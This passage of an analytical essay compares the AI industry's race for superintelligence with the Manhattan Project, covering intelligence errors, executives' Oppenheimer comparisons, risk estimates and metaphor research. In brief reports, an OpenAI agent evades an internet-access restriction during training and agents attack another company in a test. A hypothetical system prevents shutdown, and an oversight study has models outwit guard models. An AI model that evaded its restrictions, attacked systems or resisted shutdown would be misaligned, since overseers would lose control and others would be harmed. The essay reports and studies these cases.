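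Calling the competition a race is still partly accurate, since companies may cut corners to release a product first even if no war is likely. Hatz describes a mathematical model in which technology races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

The size of the United States' lead in AI matters less than whether it will grow. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Chinese AI was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). That gap might hardly matter if both countries keep improving at the same rate.

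A short lead would matter much more if AI began to do most AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's warning that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade of research in a year. At ten times the previous speed, a laboratory that reached this point four months before its rival would complete 40 months' worth of work by the time the rival got there.

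That calculation assumes that the speed-up lasts and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But testing new ideas may take time on scarce chips, however many AI researchers there are to suggest them. The rival could also steal the model, hire people who had worked on it or study the leader's products. Open-weight models show that others can catch up quickly, but a company that stopped releasing its best models would be harder to copy.

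When only the United States had nuclear weapons, its lead did not allow it to dictate to the Soviet Union, because it had only a few dozen bombs and did not want another war. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin gave up. Superintelligence might give its owner much more power, because it could invent many weapons rather than supply one. But the owner would still have to build them and be willing to use them.

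### What Washington got wrong about its rivals

Karp wrote of America's adversaries, "They will proceed." The Americans who started the Manhattan Project believed the same about Germany, with good reason, since German scientists had discovered fission. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up the idea of a large programme. When the US Army took over the American project that summer, Germany was no longer racing to build a bomb. German physicists continued with small reactor experiments but never achieved a chain reaction.

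In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked a plant in Norway that made heavy water, a material the Germans wanted for a reactor. Production resumed within months, and American bombers attacked the plant in November. The German programme was nowhere near a bomb, but the Allies didn't learn how little progress it had made until November 1944, when American investigators found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

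American officials made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, they forecast that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, with better satellite photographs, American intelligence reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

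American officials, however, underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 their intelligence agencies gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the CIA repeated the 1953 estimate three weeks later because its analysts hadn't heard about the test. The German case therefore doesn't show that rivals are always weaker than they seem.

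These cases show the value of finding out what a rival has, though they give no general rule about whether to fear one. Satellite photographs ended fears of a missile gap, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within five days. Secretly training a powerful AI model would leave no such debris, so a country's rivals might have to rely on spies, track its electricity use and chip purchases, or persuade it to allow inspections.

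## Are the heads of AI companies in the position of the atomic scientists?

Many of the physicists who built the bomb joined the project because they feared Germany would build one, and a few objected once that danger had passed. The heads of AI companies also say that rivals leave them little choice, and some compare their work with the Manhattan Project. They have much more control over what they build than the physicists had, but they are far less able to calculate the danger.

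### Which Oppenheimer?

Altman was already comparing OpenAI to the Manhattan Project in the summer of 2019, just after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. Over dinner with the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, he called the project "the level of ambition we aspire to" (Metz's profile of Altman, reprinted in the NZ Herald, 2023). OpenAI had fewer than 100 employees at about that time, while the Manhattan Project had more than 100,000 at its peak. Altman also mentioned that he and Robert Oppenheimer shared a birthday, and he paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying, "Technology happens because it is possible."

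Altman was probably thinking of a sentence by Oppenheimer, quoted in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which says that people find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them". This is true of fission, which two chemists found without looking for it. But it doesn't explain the bomb, which existed because a government chose to spend about $2 billion on it. It doesn't explain ChatGPT either, since its makers also had to raise a great deal of money.

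In September 2023, New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. According to Fortune (2023), Altman told the magazine that something like OpenAI "is supposed to be a government project". That July, he had posted that he had hoped Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. By 2025 he was comparing AI developers with scientists who ask what they have done.

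According to *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author*, Rhodes's 900-page book has become essential reading for Amodei and his employees at Anthropic. Nolan has said that AI researchers call the present their "Oppenheimer moment". Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*, three years after *Oppenheimer* came out.

When people in AI speak of an "Oppenheimer moment", it isn't obvious which moment they mean. Oppenheimer agreed to run the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942, advised the government to use the atomic bomb in June 1945, and by 1949 opposed building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Karp used the phrase in the same month as Nolan, to argue for building AI weapons quickly.

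Altman's job is closer to that of Leslie Groves, the general who ran the whole Manhattan Project and chose Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory. Metz describes Altman as someone who is not an AI researcher but sets the agenda, assembles the teams and makes the deals. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and led research before he led a company, so he fits Oppenheimer better, but he also has to do Groves's work.

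### Who decides

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up a committee to advise President Truman on the bomb. A panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported to it. In June they wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly against Japan, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The panel had some influence, but the government could have ignored it.

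*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, begins with a scene from Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* about how responsibility is divided between those who build a weapon and those who use it. Oppenheimer tells Truman that he feels he has blood on his hands. Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki don't care who built the bomb: "They care who dropped it."

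The head of an AI company makes decisions that Oppenheimer had to leave to Groves and Truman, so the company can't as easily say that responsibility lies with the president, as Truman did. OpenAI trains a model, decides when it is ready, sells it and usually runs it on machines under its own control. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test in July 2026, no president had ordered the attack. But a customer who uses a model to commit a crime shares the blame, and a company that publishes a model's weights gives up control much as the physicists did.

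OpenAI has to satisfy investors, whereas the Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government, which paid for everything and expected no profit. Altman personally negotiated Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, and by January 2023 he had secured another $10 billion.

Gates thinks governments also lack expertise in AI. He told NPR in September 2026 that the American government has plenty of people who understand rockets and nuclear weapons, because it paid for the research, but that it is "playing catch-up" on AI.

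In 1939, the government also knew less about fission than the scientists did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how Einstein and Szilard had to explain the physics in a letter to Roosevelt and then find a way to get it to him. The government caught up by hiring the experts. Hiring AI experts would be harder because companies can pay them far more. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million. Officials therefore depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the companies' models.

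Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told Denver7 that people should give some weight to warnings from those closest to the technology. He said the warnings sounded like what "we were hearing out of New Mexico" before the bombing of Japan. But the Manhattan Project was secret, so the public heard nothing from New Mexico at the time, and the main protests came from the project's laboratory in Chicago.

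### Who could stop

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. No other scientist is known to have left for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready. He later wrote that colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work.

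People who leave AI companies can publicly explain why. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Joe Benton publicly called his account of the danger "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Coxon got more attention in a week than Rotblat did in decades, but that attention didn't stop Anthropic either.

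The heads of AI companies have more power to stop their work than the atomic scientists had, at least on paper. Metz reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with investors let its board shut the technology down at any time. That November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This didn't directly test the board's power to shut down the technology, but a board that couldn't replace its chief executive would probably have struggled to do that too.

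The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the companies could not stop even if they wanted to, because a company that stopped would lose employees to competitors, its value would collapse, investors would sue and China would carry on. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, disagrees. He thinks the alarming systems are agents that work unsupervised for long periods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could give them up with almost no effect on their expected revenue, because most customers want something simpler.

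Newport probably underestimates the cost, since programmers pay well for agents that can work alone for hours. But The New Republic's claim is also too strong, because both companies stopped some of their work in 2026.

### What the atomic scientists' protests changed

Szilard first tried to limit the danger through secrecy. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in Paris and New York not to publish their work on chain reactions. The Paris team published anyway, and others followed. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists agreed to withhold such papers, including one on Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that wasn't pure enough and chose heavy water instead, which probably slowed them down.

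The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the work was being kept secret because it could lead to a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

AI companies have become more secretive too. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, citing competition and safety. Competitors had models of similar quality within about a year. Secrecy does less to slow rivals when they can buy the product and study how it behaves.

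In 1944 Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists on the Allied side, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Both refused, and they agreed to have him watched in case he leaked secrets to the Russians.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report against a surprise attack on Japan. They predicted that such an attack would start an arms race and make international control much harder. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with foreign representatives watching. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. A few days later Oppenheimer's panel advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

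Szilard then wrote a petition, dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. He and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Groves held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak in public. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. Einstein's committee was also raising money for public education that year. But the scientists did not secure the international control that Franck and Bohr wanted.

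### What the AI protests changed

Over 30,000 people signed the open letter of March 2023, which Karp opposed, but they did not get the pause they asked for. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom".

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to Democracy Now!. The letter is much closer to Szilard's petition, since many of the signatories build the technology themselves, but unlike Szilard, they could publish theirs at once. The government has not done what they asked, although it did agree to talks with China.

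On 12 September Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate. Companies could take only the first of these steps alone. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Franck could not have made a comparable promise, because he didn't run the laboratory.

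The pauses changed more than the letters did, but only temporarily. In August OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved a model planned for release in October.

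These pauses resemble one at Los Alamos in 1946. The physicist Louis Slotin was lowering a piece of metal over a plutonium core by hand when his screwdriver slipped, and the burst of radiation killed him nine days later. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand, built machines to do them by remote control, and went on making bombs. The two AI companies have likewise paused to improve their precautions, and neither has said it will stop building more powerful models.

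### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The atomic scientists once examined whether their own work might kill everyone. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled how Edward Teller raised the question in 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can turn into other nuclei and release energy. Teller wondered whether a bomb could start this reaction, which might then spread through the whole atmosphere.

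According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who directed the Chicago laboratory. In Nolan's film he takes it to Einstein instead. Washington University's *Oppenheimer* says Nolan made this change for the sake of the audience. Bethe, meanwhile, worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report known as LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first test. The reasoning before the test was probably similar. They followed the energy through four steps.

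1. Two nitrogen nuclei react and release energy. Where the physicists were unsure how much, or how often this would happen, they assumed the worst.
2. The products fly off and heat the surrounding nuclei, which in turn heat the electrons in the air.
3. The hot electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it.
4. The reaction can spread only if the first step supplies energy faster than the third removes it.

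The result is a safety factor:

*S* = energy lost per second / energy released per second.

If *S*, the ratio of the energy the air loses to the energy it releases, is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The physicists found that *S* falls as the air gets hotter, but only to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the one tested in New Mexico was a ball about 1.5 metres across. With a bomb that big, the electrons would also lose energy to passing light, through a form of the scattering that had won Compton his Nobel Prize.

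The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They admitted that their argument was complicated and short of experimental support, and wrote that further work was "highly desirable". Physicists at the Livermore laboratory did further work in 1979 and ruled the disaster out. They found that even the oceans could burn only if the water held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

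### Where "three in a million" comes from

The well-known odds come from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Later writers give different figures. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* correctly reports three in a million as Compton's limit. Horgan writes that Compton calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) puts the estimate at less than three in 100,000 and calls the story "apocryphal". The largest figure is 90 times the smallest.

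Compton may never have given any odds of ignition. Nautilus points out that many of his quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. LA-602 supports Bethe on one point, since it compares energy gained with energy lost and contains no odds.

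But a physicist can be certain and still be wrong. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The fallout made people ill on nearby islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew. A small number such as three in a million might fairly express that kind of doubt, but it would be a judgement about the calculation, not a result of it.

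### AI executives' odds

In 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. He and his co-authors call the chance of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant". "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules.

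Tegmark's own estimate is 90 per cent. Engels and colleagues, with Tegmark as senior author, cite Amodei's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible. No accepted theory gives these people an equation whose terms they could dispute. Engels and colleagues try to start such a theory by having language models play simple games in which one model tries to outwit another that is guarding it. They estimate that, for one gap in ability, guards would succeed 9 per cent of the time in one game and 52 per cent in another. They say the games are simplified.

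If every company today did the work Tegmark demands, they would probably get very different answers, and each could choose the method that suited it. His demand is still useful because each company would have to write down its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge as Bethe challenged Teller's.

Engels and colleagues also point out that the danger may recur. If the chance of losing control is *p* each time a company builds a new kind of superintelligence, and this happens every *τ* years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

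*τ* × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*).

If one AI system is built each year with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent in about six and a half years. At 1 per cent per system it takes 69 years, and at three in a million about 230,000. This calculation assumes that each system's risk is independent of the others. The risk of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was different, because nitrogen behaves the same way in every test. If one bomb could not ignite the air, neither could the next bomb of the same kind.

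Comparing Amodei's 10 or 20 per cent directly with Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would be unfair, though. Compton was considering one bomb project that the Americans could call off, while estimates like Amodei's usually cover AI built by anyone. Suppose the total risk is 15 per cent and one company could reduce it to 14.9 per cent by stopping. Its share would be one in 1,000, which is still more than 300 times Compton's supposed limit. The company might answer that the risk would rise if it left the field to less careful rivals. That could be true, but then the company needs to estimate what its rivals would do as well as what its model might do.

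Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does give them the choice. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the atomic scientists ever told the government's civilian leaders that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI executives have been more open, since they give their estimates of the risk of catastrophe in interviews, but they have gone ahead without waiting for the public's answer.

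## Whom does the comparison serve, and does it change minds?

AI executives can be open about the risk of catastrophe and still gain from talking about it. A company that says its product is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon is also saying that it is powerful, and may be hinting that governments should let only a few careful companies build it. Critics made this accusation repeatedly in 2026, though several of them also have money at stake.

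### The charge against the AI companies

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has suggested a different motive almost every time he has raised the subject. In July he said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Bomey, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) quotes him calling the worries "made up".

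Later that month Huang said people who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". This time he thought the companies wanted "to be relieved of the laws we do have", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. But he also said he didn't know their motives.

A company could have all these motives at once, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Some evidence supports the last motive. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the government. But Huang's accusation is more serious, because it concerns older laws on product liability and computer break-ins.

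In France, the complaint is mostly about competition. In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, accused his American rivals of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and said they wanted regulation to stop others from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September the finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the calls to slow down came from "those at the top of the class", and that they had a self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place" (CNA, *Calls to slow AI benefit US sector leaders, says French finance minister*).

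Lescure and Huang objected to predictions of doom and calls for a slowdown, not specifically to the nuclear comparison. But the comparison would be a good way to get the results they complain about, since few people want an open market in nuclear weapons.

### Would the companies gain?

Regulation can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A safety rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and 10 per cent for one that earns $200 million.

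Lawmakers can keep AI rules from favoring large companies by exempting small ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to developers of very large models, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the law. A company that wanted rules only to hurt its smaller competitors would have had little reason to do so, though it might still have hoped for a good reputation or a say in later laws.

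Lescure argues that if every company stopped at once, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the halt lasted, regardless of what the rules cost. That fairly describes what a worldwide slowdown would do for Anthropic and OpenAI. But the pauses the two companies announced in 2026 bound nobody else, so their rivals could use the time to catch up. Lescure's criticism therefore applies more to the companies' proposals than to what they have done so far.

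It is harder to tell whether frightening people sells AI. A bank might prefer the model everyone fears, assuming it is the best. But the same fear can lead a government to restrict access to the product. On 12 June 2026 the American government made Anthropic block access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 26 June it let a small group of American partners use Mythos again. Four days later the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon conference that it would be fair to compare such models' capabilities with digital nuclear weapons, according to *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang* (2026). The article interpreted his remark as a tacit defence of the government's policy. If Anthropic had hoped that alarming language would attract customers, it was now losing some of them because officials had started using such language too.

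### Two replies that point in opposite directions

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AI could kill everyone. Anticipating the accusation that his warning was marketing, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

A marketer would make the same denial, so it proves very little by itself. Coxon's resignation is better evidence. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which means he gave up shares by leaving, so he probably believed what he wrote. His resignation doesn't rule out a commercial motive among Anthropic's executives, because they can sincerely fear their product and still notice that the fear is useful to the company.

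Some of the warnings are also older than the products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI didn't exist until that December, so he had no model to advertise. He may have found the idea useful later, when he was recruiting researchers and raising money.

Bill Gates has claimed that AI executives play down the danger in public, rather than exaggerate it, because they need to raise money. Companies with dangerous products have usually behaved this way. American tobacco companies spent decades publicly disputing that cigarettes cause cancer, and lawsuits later uncovered internal documents in which company scientists accepted it.

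But the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because the ability that makes an AI model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, is often what the customer is paying for, whereas cancer was no part of a cigarette's appeal. Investors don't seem to have been scared off either. Anthropic warned of uncontrolled AI, cyberattacks and weapons ahead of its stock-market listing, according to Euronews' *IA incontrôlée, cyberattaques, armes* (2026). The warning doesn't clearly show that the company was sincere, since its lawyers would want it whatever its executives believed. An American company that sells shares to the public has to disclose the main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out.

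Gates could still be right that executives are more frightened in private than they admit. To find out, someone would have to compare their internal messages with their speeches, as the courts did with the tobacco companies.

### Why an interest doesn't settle the matter

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain or lose. The table also includes Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*, he said that controlling AI is an international challenge, like controlling nuclear weapons.

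| Speaker | Claim | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | There is no chance that AI ends the world by 2030 | Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows fast |
| Mensch | American companies use fear to protect their lead | Mistral competes with them |
| Lescure | Calls to slow down help the leaders | The French state indirectly owns shares in Mistral |
| Amodei | AI companies should slow down | Anthropic is one of the leaders |
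| Coxon | AI developers believe it could kill everyone | He gave up shares by leaving |
| Gates | Executives play the danger down | Long ties to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI |
| Bengio | AI needs international control, as nuclear weapons do | He leads a non-profit that works on safe AI and needs funding |

Lescure's interest is easy to miss. The state holds a stake in Mistral through the public investment bank Bpifrance, according to Boursorama's *IA et souveraineté* (2026), and his ministry was expanding its work with the company that same month. But he also told reporters that if European AI came down to Mistral alone, Europe was finished.

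A little probability shows what an interest does to a claim. When somebody makes a claim, a listener's odds that it is true should change like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of saying it if true) / (chance of saying it if false).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and an executive with a product to sell says that it is. Suppose also that he had a 90 per cent chance of saying so if it were true and an 80 per cent chance if it were false. The listener's estimate should then rise only to about 11 per cent. Now suppose instead that an employee says the same thing and loses money by doing so. If she had a 30 per cent chance of speaking up if it were true and a 5 per cent chance if it were false, the estimate should rise from 10 to 40 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that an interested speaker's claim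 is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and not evidence that it is safe.

The same reasoning applies to Huang. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion when CBS News asked him, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, why Americans should trust him. He answered that his company's success depended on the safe use of its products. That is true of ordinary accidents, which would hurt Nvidia's customers and then its sales. His answer is less reassuring about a disaster that no company expects to survive, because nobody would be left to punish Nvidia for it.

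Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist. If so, his motives don't settle whether his optimism is justified, and his reasons have to be judged on their merits. Huang says the predictions of extinction are not grounded in science, and he is right that nobody has an accepted method for calculating the risk. But without one, he can't calculate that the risk is zero either. Hans Bethe, by contrast, had worked through the physics when he called it impossible for a bomb to ignite the atmosphere.

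Huang's statements against his own interest are more informative. In August he said AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should", Hong reported. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers took this advice.

The charge of self-interest is weakest against people outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that 10 per cent didn't seem an unreasonable estimate of the risk of AI killing everyone, though he thought the risk very hard to calculate. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was already asking in 2014 whether people would be able to control AI. Teknisk Ukeblad reports both. These researchers may be wrong, and people who helped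 create a field may overrate its power, but a wish to sell Anthropic's products doesn't explain what they say.

### Keeping AI from spreading, or learning to live with it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, criticise the nuclear comparison without questioning anyone's motives. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, will change society over decades because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They use "normal" to mean that people can control AI with the kinds of methods used for other technologies, not that it is harmless.

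They object that thinking of AI as a nuclear weapon leads to non-proliferation, in which governments try to keep powerful models in a few hands. They think this would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and training a given model keeps getting cheaper. They also think it could make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied every hospital and bank with the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them.

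They would rather governments aimed for resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it no matter who has the technology. In their example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for an advertising campaign or a fraud. The email provider can see that the same message has gone to 100,000 strangers with a suspicious link, so it is in a better position to stop it.

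Governments put so much effort into nuclear non-proliferation partly because resilience does so little against a bomb. A city can build shelters and train doctors, but it can't fix its vulnerability to an explosion the way a software company can fix a flaw. Once the flaw is fixed, an attacker who relied on it has to find another. Anyone who thinks of AI as being like a nuclear weapon may therefore give up on defence too early.

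People who expect superintelligence reply that resilience depends on surviving the first attack and learning from it. A power company that can restore its computers from backups after an attack by a criminal gang might not get the chance if the attacker were a system that worked far faster than its engineers, anticipated the backups and prevented people from switching it off. They think it is safer not to build such a system until somebody knows how to control it, and to keep others from building one.

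The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much more capable systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They mainly disagree about whether such systems will arrive soon, a question that can't be settled by looking at history.

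Governments can also combine policies. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview was a form of non-proliferation, and the companies with early access could use the time to become more resilient by repairing their software. A delay like this helps much less if nobody repairs anything before a similar model becomes available to everyone.

### Do metaphors change what people want to do?

All of this matters more if comparisons influence people. The best-known evidence comes from experiments about crime that Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, then at Stanford University, published in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011).

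In the first experiment, 485 people read a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. The researchers asked what the city should do, and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring more police, and social reform, such as reducing poverty. Among readers of the beast version, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read the virus version.

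The metaphor appears to have changed the answers of about 18 in every 100 readers. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error puts that number between about 10 and 26. Across the experiments, the effect was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When the researchers asked readers what had influenced them, only 3 per cent mentioned the metaphor, and most mentioned the crime figures.

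In another experiment, the metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand the information that follows. If comparisons for AI work the same way, a nuclear comparison in a headline could matter more than one in the last paragraph.

Gerard Steen and colleagues in Amsterdam got much weaker results in 2014. They ran four experiments with the Addison report, adding a version without a metaphor, which the original study had lacked, and versions without the phrases that might have reinforced the beast or the virus. In two of the experiments, before people read anything, they also asked them which policies they preferred. The beast and the virus made no reliable difference to which policies people preferred. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

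Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran new experiments in 2015 and again found an effect. Together the studies suggest that a metaphor can shift some people's views under some conditions, and that the 18-point difference is probably larger than a politician or chief executive should expect.

Steen's result is a reason for caution about crediting the nuclear comparison with changing opinions on AI. In September 2026 the public heard Gates's remark about nuclear weapons, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and more news about the attack on Hugging Face. If support for regulation rose that month, the comparison might have had nothing to do with it, because people might have reacted to the news the same way however it was described.

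### What experiments and polls on AI show

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accuses AI companies of using catastrophe scenarios to divert attention from harm the companies already cause, Teknisk Ukeblad reports. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich have tested whether this distraction happens. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

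The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about the immediate harms. This is evidence against the distraction argument for the public, but lawmakers could still be easier to distract because they have limited time and can pass only so many bills.

The experiments also show that a few headlines can change how worried people say they are, but not whether the worry lasts or whether the word "nuclear" adds to it.

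In a 2023 poll, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed some 2,400 American adults the Center for AI Safety's statement, which mentions both AI and nuclear war. About 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. But when asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, about 42 per cent chose nuclear war and only 4 per cent chose AI. Many people evidently agreed with the statement without thinking the two equally likely to cause extinction. Opinions may have changed a great deal since then. The poll also didn't compare different wordings, so it can't show whether mentioning nuclear war made the statement more persuasive.

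To test whether the comparison changes minds, researchers could give three groups the same facts about AI. One group would also read that AI is like nuclear weapons, another that it is like electricity, and the third would get no comparison. The researchers would then ask everyone about particular policies, such as restricting chip sales or paying hospitals to protect their computers, and repeat the questions a month later. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the nuclear group would favour the restrictions more and the protection less. The study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points on an evenly divided question.

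### What scholars get from the comparison

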